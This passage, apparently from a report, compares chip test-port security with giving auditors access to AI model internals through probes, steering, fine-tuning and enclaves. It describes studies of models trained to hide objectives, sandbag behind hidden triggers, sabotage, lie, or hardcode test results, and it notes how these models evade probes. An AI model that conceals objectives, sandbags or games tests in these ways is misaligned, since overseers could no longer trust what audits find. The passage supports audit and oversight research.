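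Scan access and the chip's production keys are never available together. The manufacturer cannot load the chip's root secrets while the chip is in RAW or TEST_UNLOCKED, only after it has left testing for good. The hardware also mixes the current state into the calculation of the chip's working keys, so a chip in a test state derives different keys from the ones it uses in production.

To reopen a production chip by moving it into the RMA state, the manufacturer needs a token unique to that chip. RMA is short for "return material authorization", the paperwork for sending back a faulty product. Before the chip enters RMA, hardware erases everything that the owner (usually the company that built the chip into its product) has stored in flash memory. Scan and debugging then work again, but the old keys cannot be recreated. The chip can never go back into service and can only move to the SCRAP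 state.

These precautions partly guard against the manufacturer. OpenTitan notes that the manufacturer controls the RMA token and might abuse it, for example by reopening a customer's chip to impersonate that customer. Because of the erasure and the changed keys, the manufacturer gets back hardware without the customer's identity or data. An owner who does not want to rely on these precautions can choose PROD_END, a state from which no token leads to RMA.

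OpenTitan deliberately offers no temporary debug access to a chip in production, even for someone who can prove authorisation. Its designers explain that providing this access properly would require the chip to count its restarts, run a tamper-resistant timer and require a fresh signed response each time, so that nobody could reuse an old authorisation. Even then, whoever had the access could take over the chip without its processor detecting it. The designers judged this too dangerous. An auditor of a working AI model would be asking for very similar access.

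### The rules for smart-card chips

Manufacturers have smart-card chips certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. An accredited laboratory examines the chip, and a national authority issues the certificate. A protection profile sets out the requirements for each kind of product. The latest profile for these chips is Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales' *Security IC Platform Protection Profile* (2025), which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has certified.

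The profile lists "abuse of functionality" among the threats. An attacker might read or change data, or switch off protections, by using functions that nobody should use after delivery. Delivery is the point at which the chip leaves the manufacturer's control, either on a wafer or already packaged. Before delivery, designated staff must test every chip exhaustively at defined stages. After delivery, one requirement limits what the test features can do, and a linked requirement limits whether anybody can use them at all.

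A manufacturer may use either limit or both, as long as the result satisfies a single policy. Under that policy, someone who gets the test features running after delivery must not be able to disclose or alter user data or security data, or to reconstruct the chip's software. They also must not be able to gather substantial information about how the protections work if it could help with other attacks. The profile mentions passwords, removal and fuses as possible methods but goes no further, on the grounds that more detail would help attackers. Test software may stay on the chip after delivery if the evaluation confirms that nobody can abuse it.

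The rule therefore requires a result but not a particular method. A test mode protected by a strong enough password could pass, so the rule is looser than the popular picture, in which the test mode is permanently disabled when the chip ships. The same profile has an optional set of requirements for chips that accept new software in the field from authenticated users, so smart-card makers evidently don't think every access route has to be permanently closed.

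The laboratory sees far more than a customer does. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales require the manufacturer to provide all necessary information about what the test features can do and the architecture that restricts them. The evaluators must then analyse how effective the restrictions are. They also receive the chip's detailed design and implementation, run their own tests, and carry out the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis in the Common Criteria, which assumes a highly capable attacker. However, the clause on test features concerns information, so it does not in itself entitle the laboratory to a chip whose test mode is still open.

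All this gives outsiders knowledge that would be dangerous if an attacker obtained it. According to the profile, attacks through test features usually require design information, and the manufacturer must protect its design data, test data and production equipment. The smart card industry is thus a working example of how to show accredited outsiders the most sensitive designs while keeping them secret from everyone else. But the laboratory's task is easier than an AI auditor's in one respect, because it can evaluate the chip without seeing any cardholder's keys or personal data. The card's issuer adds those later, when it prepares the chip for a particular person.

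In March 2026, Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) announced the certified profile and a companion document, whose optional modules require a higher level of assurance. One of these modules covers the limits on test features. The higher level includes a formal model of the security policy, which is a mathematical statement of what the chip must prevent.

### An unexplained feature in the iPhone

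Consumer chips do not necessarily go through this kind of evaluation, and powerful hardware features can end up in products by accident or neglect. The security company Kaspersky found one while investigating an attack on its own researchers' iPhones, which it named Operation Triangulation. The attack exploited four previously unknown flaws and began with a malicious iMessage attachment that the phone processed without showing the user anything.

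One of the four was in hardware. Recent iPhones have a protection for the most sensitive parts of the operating system's memory that should hold even if an attacker has broken through the software defences. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) found that the attackers had bypassed it by writing to hardware registers that Apple's software never used. The researchers found no reference to these registers in the phone's firmware or Apple's published source code. The attack worked on five generations of Apple's phone chips, from the A12 to the A16, and the M1 chip in Mac computers had the same feature.

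The researchers guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory had used the feature for debugging or testing, or that someone had included it by mistake. Some of the registers belonged to a debugging block for the graphics coprocessor, but the purpose of others remained unclear. The researchers did not know whether Apple or a supplier had designed the feature, or how the attackers had learned to use it, since each write needed a 20-bit check value calculated from a table that appeared nowhere in the software.

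In January 2024, the hardware specialist Hector Martin recognised the check value as an error-correcting code. Larin and colleagues concluded from this, and from the feature's unstable behaviour in their experiments, that it gives direct access to the cache, a small fast memory close to the processor. They now describe it as a cache debugging feature. The attackers could in principle have discovered the feature by experiment, but they would have had to work out a great many unknowns, and the researchers still call its discovery a mystery.

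Apple could not remove the circuit from phones it had already sold, so it released a software update that blocks access to the relevant addresses. The feature is not a scan chain, and nobody outside Apple has confirmed that it was meant for testing. Only secrecy protected it, and someone had discovered it. A developer who leaves an undocumented way to read a model's activations in the software that serves customers would take a similar risk, though software is much easier to replace than a circuit.

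### What closing costs later

A manufacturer that permanently disables test access to a chip also locks out its own engineers, who may need it when chips fail in service. Some of these failures are hard to explain without looking inside the chip. For example, a vendor needed test access to discover that some of Google's suspect chips now failed tests they had once passed.

OpenTitan's states let a buyer choose between stronger protection against scan access and the ability to diagnose failures. A chip in PROD_END gives the strongest assurance that nobody will ever use scan to look inside, but this also prevents its maker from using scan to find out why it failed. A chip in PROD can be reopened, but doing so erases its data and keys and ends its useful life. That loss is acceptable if the fault is a broken wire. If the fault appears only with a particular key or particular stored data, the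 erasure may remove the conditions that caused it, and the chip would then seem to work perfectly.

Investigators of an AI incident would often be in that second position. They would want to examine the model that misbehaved with its weights unchanged, along with the conversation that preceded the incident if possible. Erasing the secrets first, as OpenTitan does, would leave them nothing to investigate. They would need temporary access to a system with all its secrets in place, the one kind of access that OpenTitan's designers decided was too dangerous to build.

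## What internal access adds to an audit of an AI model

Opening a working model to an outsider while it still contains secrets is risky, so a developer can reasonably ask what the auditor gains beyond what prompts and replies provide. A scan chain lets a tester both read and set a chip's state, but a developer can grant one kind of access to an AI model without the other. For example, the developer might let an auditor read activations without changing anything, or train the model further without seeing its activations.

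### Reading and writing

An auditor reads a model's internals by copying activations with a hook or by computing gradients. This corresponds to observability in a chip. A common use of activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from them things such as whether the model is lying.

Writing to a model's internals is the counterpart of controllability in scan testing, and there are two main ways to do it. Steering changes the activations during a single run without changing the weights, so it is close to shifting a chosen pattern into a scan chain. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model on more examples. This has no counterpart in scan testing, because loading the flip-flops does not rewire the chip.

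| Operation | Chip | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the state | Shift the flip-flops' contents out | Copy activations, compute gradients |
| Set the state | Shift a pattern in | Steer the activations |
| Change the object itself | Not part of scan testing | Fine-tune the weights |

An auditor who fine-tunes a model is then testing a slightly different model. The result shows what the original could do after a little more training, which is useful for finding hidden abilities but less useful for learning how the unmodified model behaves.

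Steering has a related weakness. If an auditor pushes activations to values that no ordinary text would produce, nobody knows how a sound model should respond, so any odd behaviour may come from the push itself. Chip testers avoid this problem because the logic has one correct response even to a state the chip would never reach in ordinary use, and a simulator can compute it.

The need for internal control is also less obvious in a language model than in a chip. A chip's pins give a tester very poor control over flip-flops deep inside, which is why the 32-bit counter took over an hour to test. But a prompt affects every layer of a language model. Some developers also let an auditor prefill a reply, which means writing its opening words and letting the model continue. Outside methods should therefore work better on models than pin tests do on chips, and in some experiments they do.

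### The argument of 2024

When Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied on queries and limited documentation. Some companies wanted access to stay limited. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

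Part of their argument is that gradients can guide the search for failures. An auditor without them has to try many inputs and compare the results. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient-based attacks on an open model and then also worked on these closed ones. This shows that gradients are useful, but also that an outsider can sometimes use another model's gradients instead.

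Auditors can also attack a model's activations directly, without looking for a prompt that would produce them. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are easier to find this way, because a model represents concepts more abstractly in its inner layers than in its input. If a model withstands such attacks, the auditor has more reason to think that no prompt will cause the failure. The evidence they cite for this comes from vision models.

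Their broadest point is that queries can show that a fault exists but can never rule one out, since nobody can try every prompt. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. If an auditor trains classifiers on a model's activations and none can tell whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. This is a good argument in principle, but a classifier can fail because it is too weak or is trained on the wrong layer. A capable model's activations will also usually encode what a user has said about their politics, whether or not the model panders.

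An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune a model can look for harmful abilities that safety training may have only suppressed, because a small amount of further training can bring them back. However, Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques and did not run the same audit with and without internal access to measure how much difference it makes.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a comparison in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model (a program that scores replies during training in place of human raters) and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover this objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed had only black-box access, and Goyal and colleagues contrast it with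 a successful team that had the weights and the training data.

Access to the training data may have mattered as much as access to the weights. The data included documents that described the reward model's supposed flaws, so a team could in principle find the objective by searching the data, without examining the model's activations. Only one team was limited to black-box access, so its failure could also have been due to bad luck or a lack of skill.

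Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their version learned habits such as adding film recommendations and needless decimal places, because the documents said that reward models favour them. Two unusual prompting methods had drawn out information about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model. Both almost always failed on the rebuilt model after it was trained to conceal the objective.

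The researchers then examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into many "features", some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature was active when the model recommended a film, when it added decimals and when it urged the user to vote. It was also active on the training documents that described these habits, which suggests that the model had connected them. But in the original Llama model the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

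### How much access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, varying how much of a model an auditor could read, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a neural network the auditor could train to analyse the results. They call this network a probe, even when it receives only the model's outputs. For every combination, they trained probes on cases with known answers and scored them on new cases, repeating this 64 times with different random choices.

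At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or log-probabilities, and further levels added hidden layers (the layers between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. No level allowed steering or fine-tuning, so the experiment measures the value of read access alone.

| Task | Models audited | Data | Size of probe, in parameters |
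|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a swapped response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people:

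gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

If a model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in the other, the gap is 0.15. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error in estimating this gap by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, and estimating an average mainly requires more outputs.

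In the swapped-response task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose the other input so that the yes-or-no answer changed but the response still looked plausible. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

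Probes that received only the answer stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power they had, because a "yes" that belongs to another input looks like any other "yes". Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it still carries information about the input that later layers have lost. These gains brought the average to only about 0.69, so internal access made detection possible but not reliable.

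This task is directly relevant to whether an auditor can trust a developer who operates the interface. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers of activations is harder than changing an answer. In their experiment, though, the developer passed on the genuine activations for the substituted input. They did not test a developer who also altered the activations, which would pose a different problem.

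#### Lies on request

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which a language model says whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. The model was told to answer truthfully in some transcripts and to deceive in others. A false answer counted as a lie if the model normally got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply but not these instructions.

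Without access to hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave an average AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Nearly all of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it was trained on 3,000 transcripts.

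These probes needed little data, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit what leaves the developer's servers. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them to 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, one layer for 3,000 replies takes up about 1.5 megabytes, compared with about 140 gigabytes for the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. An auditor who knows in advance what to measure may therefore need far less than the raw activations.

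The value of access differed between models. Probes that used only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral's model and 0.08 on Gemma. An access rule calibrated on Gemma would underestimate how much access auditors of Mistral's model need.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. These included denying knowledge of the answer to a dangerous question, choosing a wrong option when the user had stated a harmful purpose, and the model misdescribing its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. When the lie was choosing a wrong option, probes on Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, which is no better than guessing. More training data tended to make the results on new lies slightly worse, and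 more access also worsened them for some kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason.

The paper presents its three tasks as illustrations, and the trade-offs may differ elsewhere. Only the lie-detection task used large language models, and it had a single objective and used benchmark transcripts instead of a realistic audit. The small classifiers in the other two tasks take five numbers as input and have just 56 activations in their hidden layers. The highest level of access did not include weights or training data. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources, so each score is a minimum for what an auditor could do.

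### The missing correct answer

A chip tester would not accept a fall like the one from 0.99 to 0.67, and would not usually face one, because the chip's design determines the expected bits. Nobody designed a language model's activations, and no specification gives the values they should have in layer 40, for example, when the model is honest.

Activations can be correct in a narrow sense, because anyone with the weights can rerun a prompt and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. But a rerun only checks that the hardware did the calculation properly, which is roughly what a scan test checks in a chip. If training has produced a deceptive model, a perfect rerun will reproduce the deception. The auditor is looking for what a chip engineer would call a design fault, and scan testing does not find those either.

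Auditors also lack a fault model like the list of possible stuck wires that a computer can generate for a circuit. Nobody can list all the ways an AI model can be deceptive, so auditors can't say that an audit has covered 99% of them.

Probes can work without a specification because they learn from labelled examples, but someone has to supply the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, in which a model says something because of what it will lead someone else to believe. They describe several ways an apparent example can mislead.

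Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Likewise, a model that has learned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

Another is role-play. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test prompt that cast it as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini assured the President that all was well, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and gaze. Under the test's rules, this would count as dishonest, yet Gemini may have been writing fiction. Prompts can also change what a model takes to be true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get the model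 to say otherwise, so its false claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

The transcripts that Goyal and colleagues used for training may not show real deception, because a model that gives a wrong answer on request is following instructions. Researchers could instead take their labels from a model's written reasoning, where the model sometimes states an intention to deceive. But this method would label deception as honest whenever the model didn't write down its intention, and those are the cases auditors most need internal access to find.

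Smith and colleagues argue that no one can currently check whether a probe trained on simple lies would also work on strategic deception, and that a developer is unlikely to delay a release because of a reading that no one can check. They do not claim that such a probe will fail, and it may work.

### Testing the tests on planted faults

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and seeing which methods find it. Anthropic, which conducted what it calls an alignment audit of Claude Opus 4 before release (described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*), has since tried this on its own methods. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent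 identified all three saboteurs and did not accuse either harmless model. But this was an easy test, because the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

*AuditBench* is harder and much larger. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, giving 56 models. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. They repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

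With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best results came from three black-box tools in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers. These raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or steered activations raised the average from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker concealment training. On models with stronger concealment training, the internal tools did slightly worse than chat.

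Steering the models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those. Writing to a model's internals has this weakness when nobody knows what the right response would be.

The internal tools often produced a relevant clue that the agent failed to use. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert, or a more capable agent than the Claude Haiku 4.5 used here, might have done better. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also think that more work on the tools would improve the results. Even so, internal access does not automatically improve an audit, and in this experiment better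 prompts would have helped an auditor more.

#### A reading nobody trusted

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) compared reading and writing more directly in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. At the British AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

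In the first phase, this team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' activations but not train the models. It judged only one of the five models correctly. A deception probe gave clearly raised readings across many tests on one of the sandbagging models, code-named Cedar, but the team did not trust the probe and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its distrust of the probe was reasonable, because the team that prepared the models had given two of them a habit of using double negatives, which falsely set off the probes. The auditors could see this happening but had no good way to correct for it.

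In the second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models. They trained Cedar on a single correct solution to a test problem, and its scores rose so sharply that they now confidently identified it as sandbagging. They ran out of time to do the same for the other sandbagging model on the one test where it was underperforming. When the researchers did so later, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

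Fine-tuning succeeded here largely because the evidence was a test score. The test problems have correct answers, so the auditors could compare results before and after training without interpreting activations. The method still gave some false alarms, because a little training also raised the scores of harmless models, in one case by 10 points. It was more reliable at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, and the auditors judged only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues add that models with a planted trigger may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities to further their own goals.

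#### How far planted faults can take an auditor

A collection of models with planted faults gives auditors something like the chip engineer's fault list, because they can count how many faults a method finds. But the count depends heavily on the way the faults were planted. Averaged over all the tools in *AuditBench*, the auditing agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group a naturally occurring fault would resemble. It might be harder to find than any of the planted ones, since the narrow training used to plant faults changes a small part of a model's internal representations and leaves readable traces.

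Even after planting a fault in a model, researchers can't be certain that they have labelled the model correctly. Smith and colleagues note that training a model to act deceptively may only teach it an automatic response. Researchers can try to plant a false belief and then train the model to hide it, but once the model hides it well, they lose much of the evidence that the planting worked. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that also affect what the model does, though this narrows the range of faults researchers can study.

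Chip makers have a similar gap between modelled faults and real ones, but they can measure it because customers such as Google return defective chips and engineers can work out which tests missed them. Auditors have some natural examples of faults that show up in a model's behaviour, such as cheating on programming tasks. They may have none of strategic deception, because Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that current models do not yet show it in natural settings. Probes are therefore hardest to validate on well-concealed faults, which are the main reason to look inside a model, and easiest on faults that a good outside test might catch anyway.

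## Published designs for an audit interface to model internals

The researchers who ran the British sandbagging game had prepared the models themselves, so, unlike a company that sells access to its model, they had no trade secrets to keep from the auditors. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) observes that evaluators rarely get a copy of frontier weights unless they have deep ties to the developer, for example as its employees.

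Several groups have therefore worked on bringing the auditor's tools to the model. The tools and the model would run on a computer that neither the auditor nor the developer can see inside, and only agreed results would leave it. Much of this is still a proposal, but two projects in 2026 each tested a different half of the design.

### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who don't want to trust the company, which could in theory read their data, or run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* dates the first commercial enclaves to 2004. Those protected ordinary processors, but large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which gained comparable protection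 only recently, with NVIDIA's H100.

The processor creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician who pulled out the memory chips would find only encrypted data. The hardware also disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces inside the enclave, according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*. Engineers normally use these features to pause a program and examine its state, so they are the nearest thing an ordinary server has to a scan port. Without these features, an auditor can see a model's activations only if software inside the enclave passes them on, and the developer and the auditor have to agree on that software in advance.

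They also need to know that the enclave is really running it. Attestation serves this purpose. It is a signed statement from the hardware saying exactly which software it is running. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each processor at the factory, and the processor derives a private signing key from them. Because the manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues describe how the two sides get from such a signature to a decision to send their data:

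1. Measurement. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, computes a hash of the next layer before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the software changes. The processor signs a report that contains these measurements.
2. Reproducible builds. A hash shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one. Engineers therefore publish the source code and arrange the build so that anyone who repeats it gets an identical file, and so an identical hash.
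3. Verification. Each side sends the enclave a random number that the report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. It checks the signature, compares every hash with the expected one, and sends its confidential data only if they all match.

Hardware commonly stores the measurements as a running value:

m_new = H(m_old, H(layer))

where H is the hash function. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so software that loads later cannot erase the trace of software that loaded before it.

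If a developer secretly adds a line to the agreed program that copies the auditor's questions to an outside file, the program's hash changes. It no longer matches the hash the auditor got by building the published code, so the auditor sends nothing. Other people can also build the code and check the hash for the auditor. Every honest person who builds it gets the same hash, so only one of them needs to publish a mismatch to expose the substitution.

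The signed report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The key ties the encrypted connection to the enclave that produced the report, so a dishonest operator can't show the auditor a genuine report from one machine and then receive the data on another.

#### What both sides still have to trust

A measurement identifies the software but does not make it safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote login, so an administrator could change the program after the signed report has gone out. Software for enclaves therefore leaves out remote login, and even support for a keyboard and screen. Somebody still has to check the rest of the code for mistakes.

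The lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in firmware, are closed-source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Both sides have to trust the manufacturer, as they already do when they accept its signatures. The risk is reduced because every user of the same hardware gets the same firmware, and an operator can't give one victim a special version. But if a chip's secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, the signatures can no longer be trusted. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves directly.

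Trask and colleagues say that the cloud company and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee. That is a reasonable description if the attestation works as designed and the software has no serious flaws. The guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about the two companies' incentives as well as about encryption.

A large model also needs protection on both the GPUs and the ordinary processor that controls them. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that attests both together. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100, the prototype added a single-digit percentage to the GPU's computing time for each request, not counting overhead from the protected hardware. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports an added delay of just under 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Enclaves therefore add little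 overhead to ordinary conversation with a model. Neither measurement included reading the activations, which adds much more.

### The instrumentation interface

The idea of using enclaves for deeper audits goes back at least to Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, the European Union's term). They wanted evaluators to have de facto white-box access without being able to copy the weights. They mapped the threats to this arrangement and proposed combining enclaves with limits on what may leave them. At the time, they doubted that enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

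*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, develops the idea into the closest published counterpart to a chip's test port. The model runs inside an enclave, and the auditor reaches it through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which provides signals for analysis without revealing the weights. Anything the auditor takes away must pass through an egress pipeline, a controlled exit that limits how much the results could help someone extract the model.

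Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels where Tlaie works on enclave-based evaluations, has published a closely related design. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe it from the side of Tinfoil, the company whose enclave platform Pour Demain used. The design gives an auditor four kinds of access:

| Function | What the auditor can do with it |
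|---|---|
| Activation capture | Copy the activations at chosen layers, for example to train a probe |
| Representation steering | Change activations during a run and see how the model's behaviour changes |
| Expert-routing analysis | See which parts of the model handle each token |
| Input gradients | Calculate which small changes to an input would most affect the output |

Only some models use expert routing. They split the feed-forward step into many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to just a few of them. The choice of experts is part of the model's internal state, and an auditor could check whether it differs between test prompts and similar prompts from ordinary use.

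With capture and steering, an auditor can read and write the internal state, as a chip tester can. The list does not include fine-tuning, a serious omission because the British auditors could not identify the sandbagging model Cedar with confidence until they fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning could in principle also take place inside an enclave, with the altered weights staying there, but training needs far more memory than running a model, and the developer would have to approve much more code.

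#### What may leave

The simplest egress control is a limit on volume. Suppose an audit of Llama 3 70B has an allowance of 1.4 gigabytes, 1% of the size of the weights. The auditor could use it to take out the residual stream for a little over 1,000 tokens, or about two pages of text. The same allowance would cover more than 900 sets of compressed readings like those Goyal and colleagues used to detect lies, with each set drawn from 3,000 replies. Under such a limit, the auditor has to do most of the analysis inside the enclave and take out only summaries.

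A limit on the volume of exported data cannot protect very small secrets. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive. If an auditor captures the activations for one token at every layer, the data contain one list of numbers per layer, and the length of each list is the model's width. An engineer can use the number of layers and the width to make a fair estimate of the size of many models. The controls therefore also have to cover the kind of information that leaves. Pour Demain's design restricts exports and monitors them.

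A strict interface could run a probe inside the enclave and release only its score, as some chips compare their own test results and report only pass or fail. This would protect the developer well but make a misleading probe harder to recognise. The British auditors could see that double negatives were setting off their deception probes, but an auditor who received only one score per conversation would probably have missed this.

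#### Who runs the machine

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently, to persuade as many developers as possible to take part. A developer that would never send its weights to an auditor's data centre might accept another location.

The trials so far have run in different places. Pour Demain used an outside company's platform, whereas the Google pilot described below ran in Google's own cloud. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues set out, either side may start the enclave and pay for it, and the only special power this gives them is to switch it off. This matters in an audit with a deadline, because a developer who disliked the direction of the work could stop it, if it had started the enclave, without seeing any of the auditor's data.

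The ICML paper also presents a formal threat model and analyzes the remaining risks. Because the instrumentation layer is still a design, the paper suggests starting with a pilot facility of limited scope. No experiment has yet shown how much an auditor could find through the interface, or how much of a model a determined thief could reconstruct from the pipeline's output.

### The cost of hooks inside an enclave

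Pour Demain has taken a step towards such a facility by running vLLM-Lens, hook software from the UK's AI Security Institute, inside an enclave. vLLM-Lens is an add-on to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models quickly.

An auditor using vLLM-Lens adds an instruction to an ordinary request, either to return the activations at certain layers or to change them in a specified way. The library attaches hooks to those layers. Because vLLM processes many requests at once, the library tracks which activations belong to which request, so that steering one conversation does not alter another. It copies the requested activations from the GPU to ordinary memory, compresses them losslessly, and returns them with the model's reply. At its release, vLLM-Lens worked only with the residual stream, which is enough for capture and steering, but expert routing and input gradients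 need additional code.

Pour Demain tested this on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Tlaie and Farrell's doubt about models with billions of parameters is therefore out of date. The trial showed that the method runs at this scale, but it put no real secret at risk because anyone can download GLM-5.1.

With the hooks attached, protecting the computation in an enclave made GLM-5.1 33.4% slower than running the same software unprotected. Without hooks, in vLLM's normal fast mode, the protection cost only 6.7%. McCann-Sayles and Verma give a range of 33 to 38% for GLM-5.1, but their table attaches only the lower figure to that model. The 38.3% belongs to a second model, which they do not name, and so do all the times in seconds:

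| Setup | Unprotected, second model | In an enclave, second model | Added by the enclave, second model | Added by the enclave, GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM in fast mode | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM in slow mode, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
| vLLM in slow mode with vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The middle row shows that most of the slowdown comes from leaving vLLM's fast mode. A GPU waits for instructions from an ordinary processor, and generating one token takes hundreds of them. In its fast mode, vLLM records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. A replay runs only the recorded GPU operations, so it skips hooks, which are ordinary program code. vLLM-Lens therefore has to use a slower mode that issues every instruction separately.

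Enclaves make this slow mode even slower. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed inside an enclave, but the hardware has to encrypt everything that passes between the GPU and the ordinary processor. This traffic is light in fast mode but heavy in slow mode, where the enclave adds 33.1% overhead even without hooks. Hooks add only about five more percentage points.

These percentages understate the slowdown an auditor would notice, because each compares running with and without an enclave in the same mode. Going from the fast mode without protection to vLLM-Lens in an enclave raises the time from 0.445 to 2.168 seconds, or almost fivefold. Most of that increase comes from giving up the fast mode, which slows the second model by a factor of about 3.6 on its own. The slowdown depends heavily on the workload. vLLM-Lens was only about 20% slower than plain vLLM when answering 1,000 prompts with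 a 30-billion-parameter model outside an enclave, probably because each instruction then did work for many prompts.

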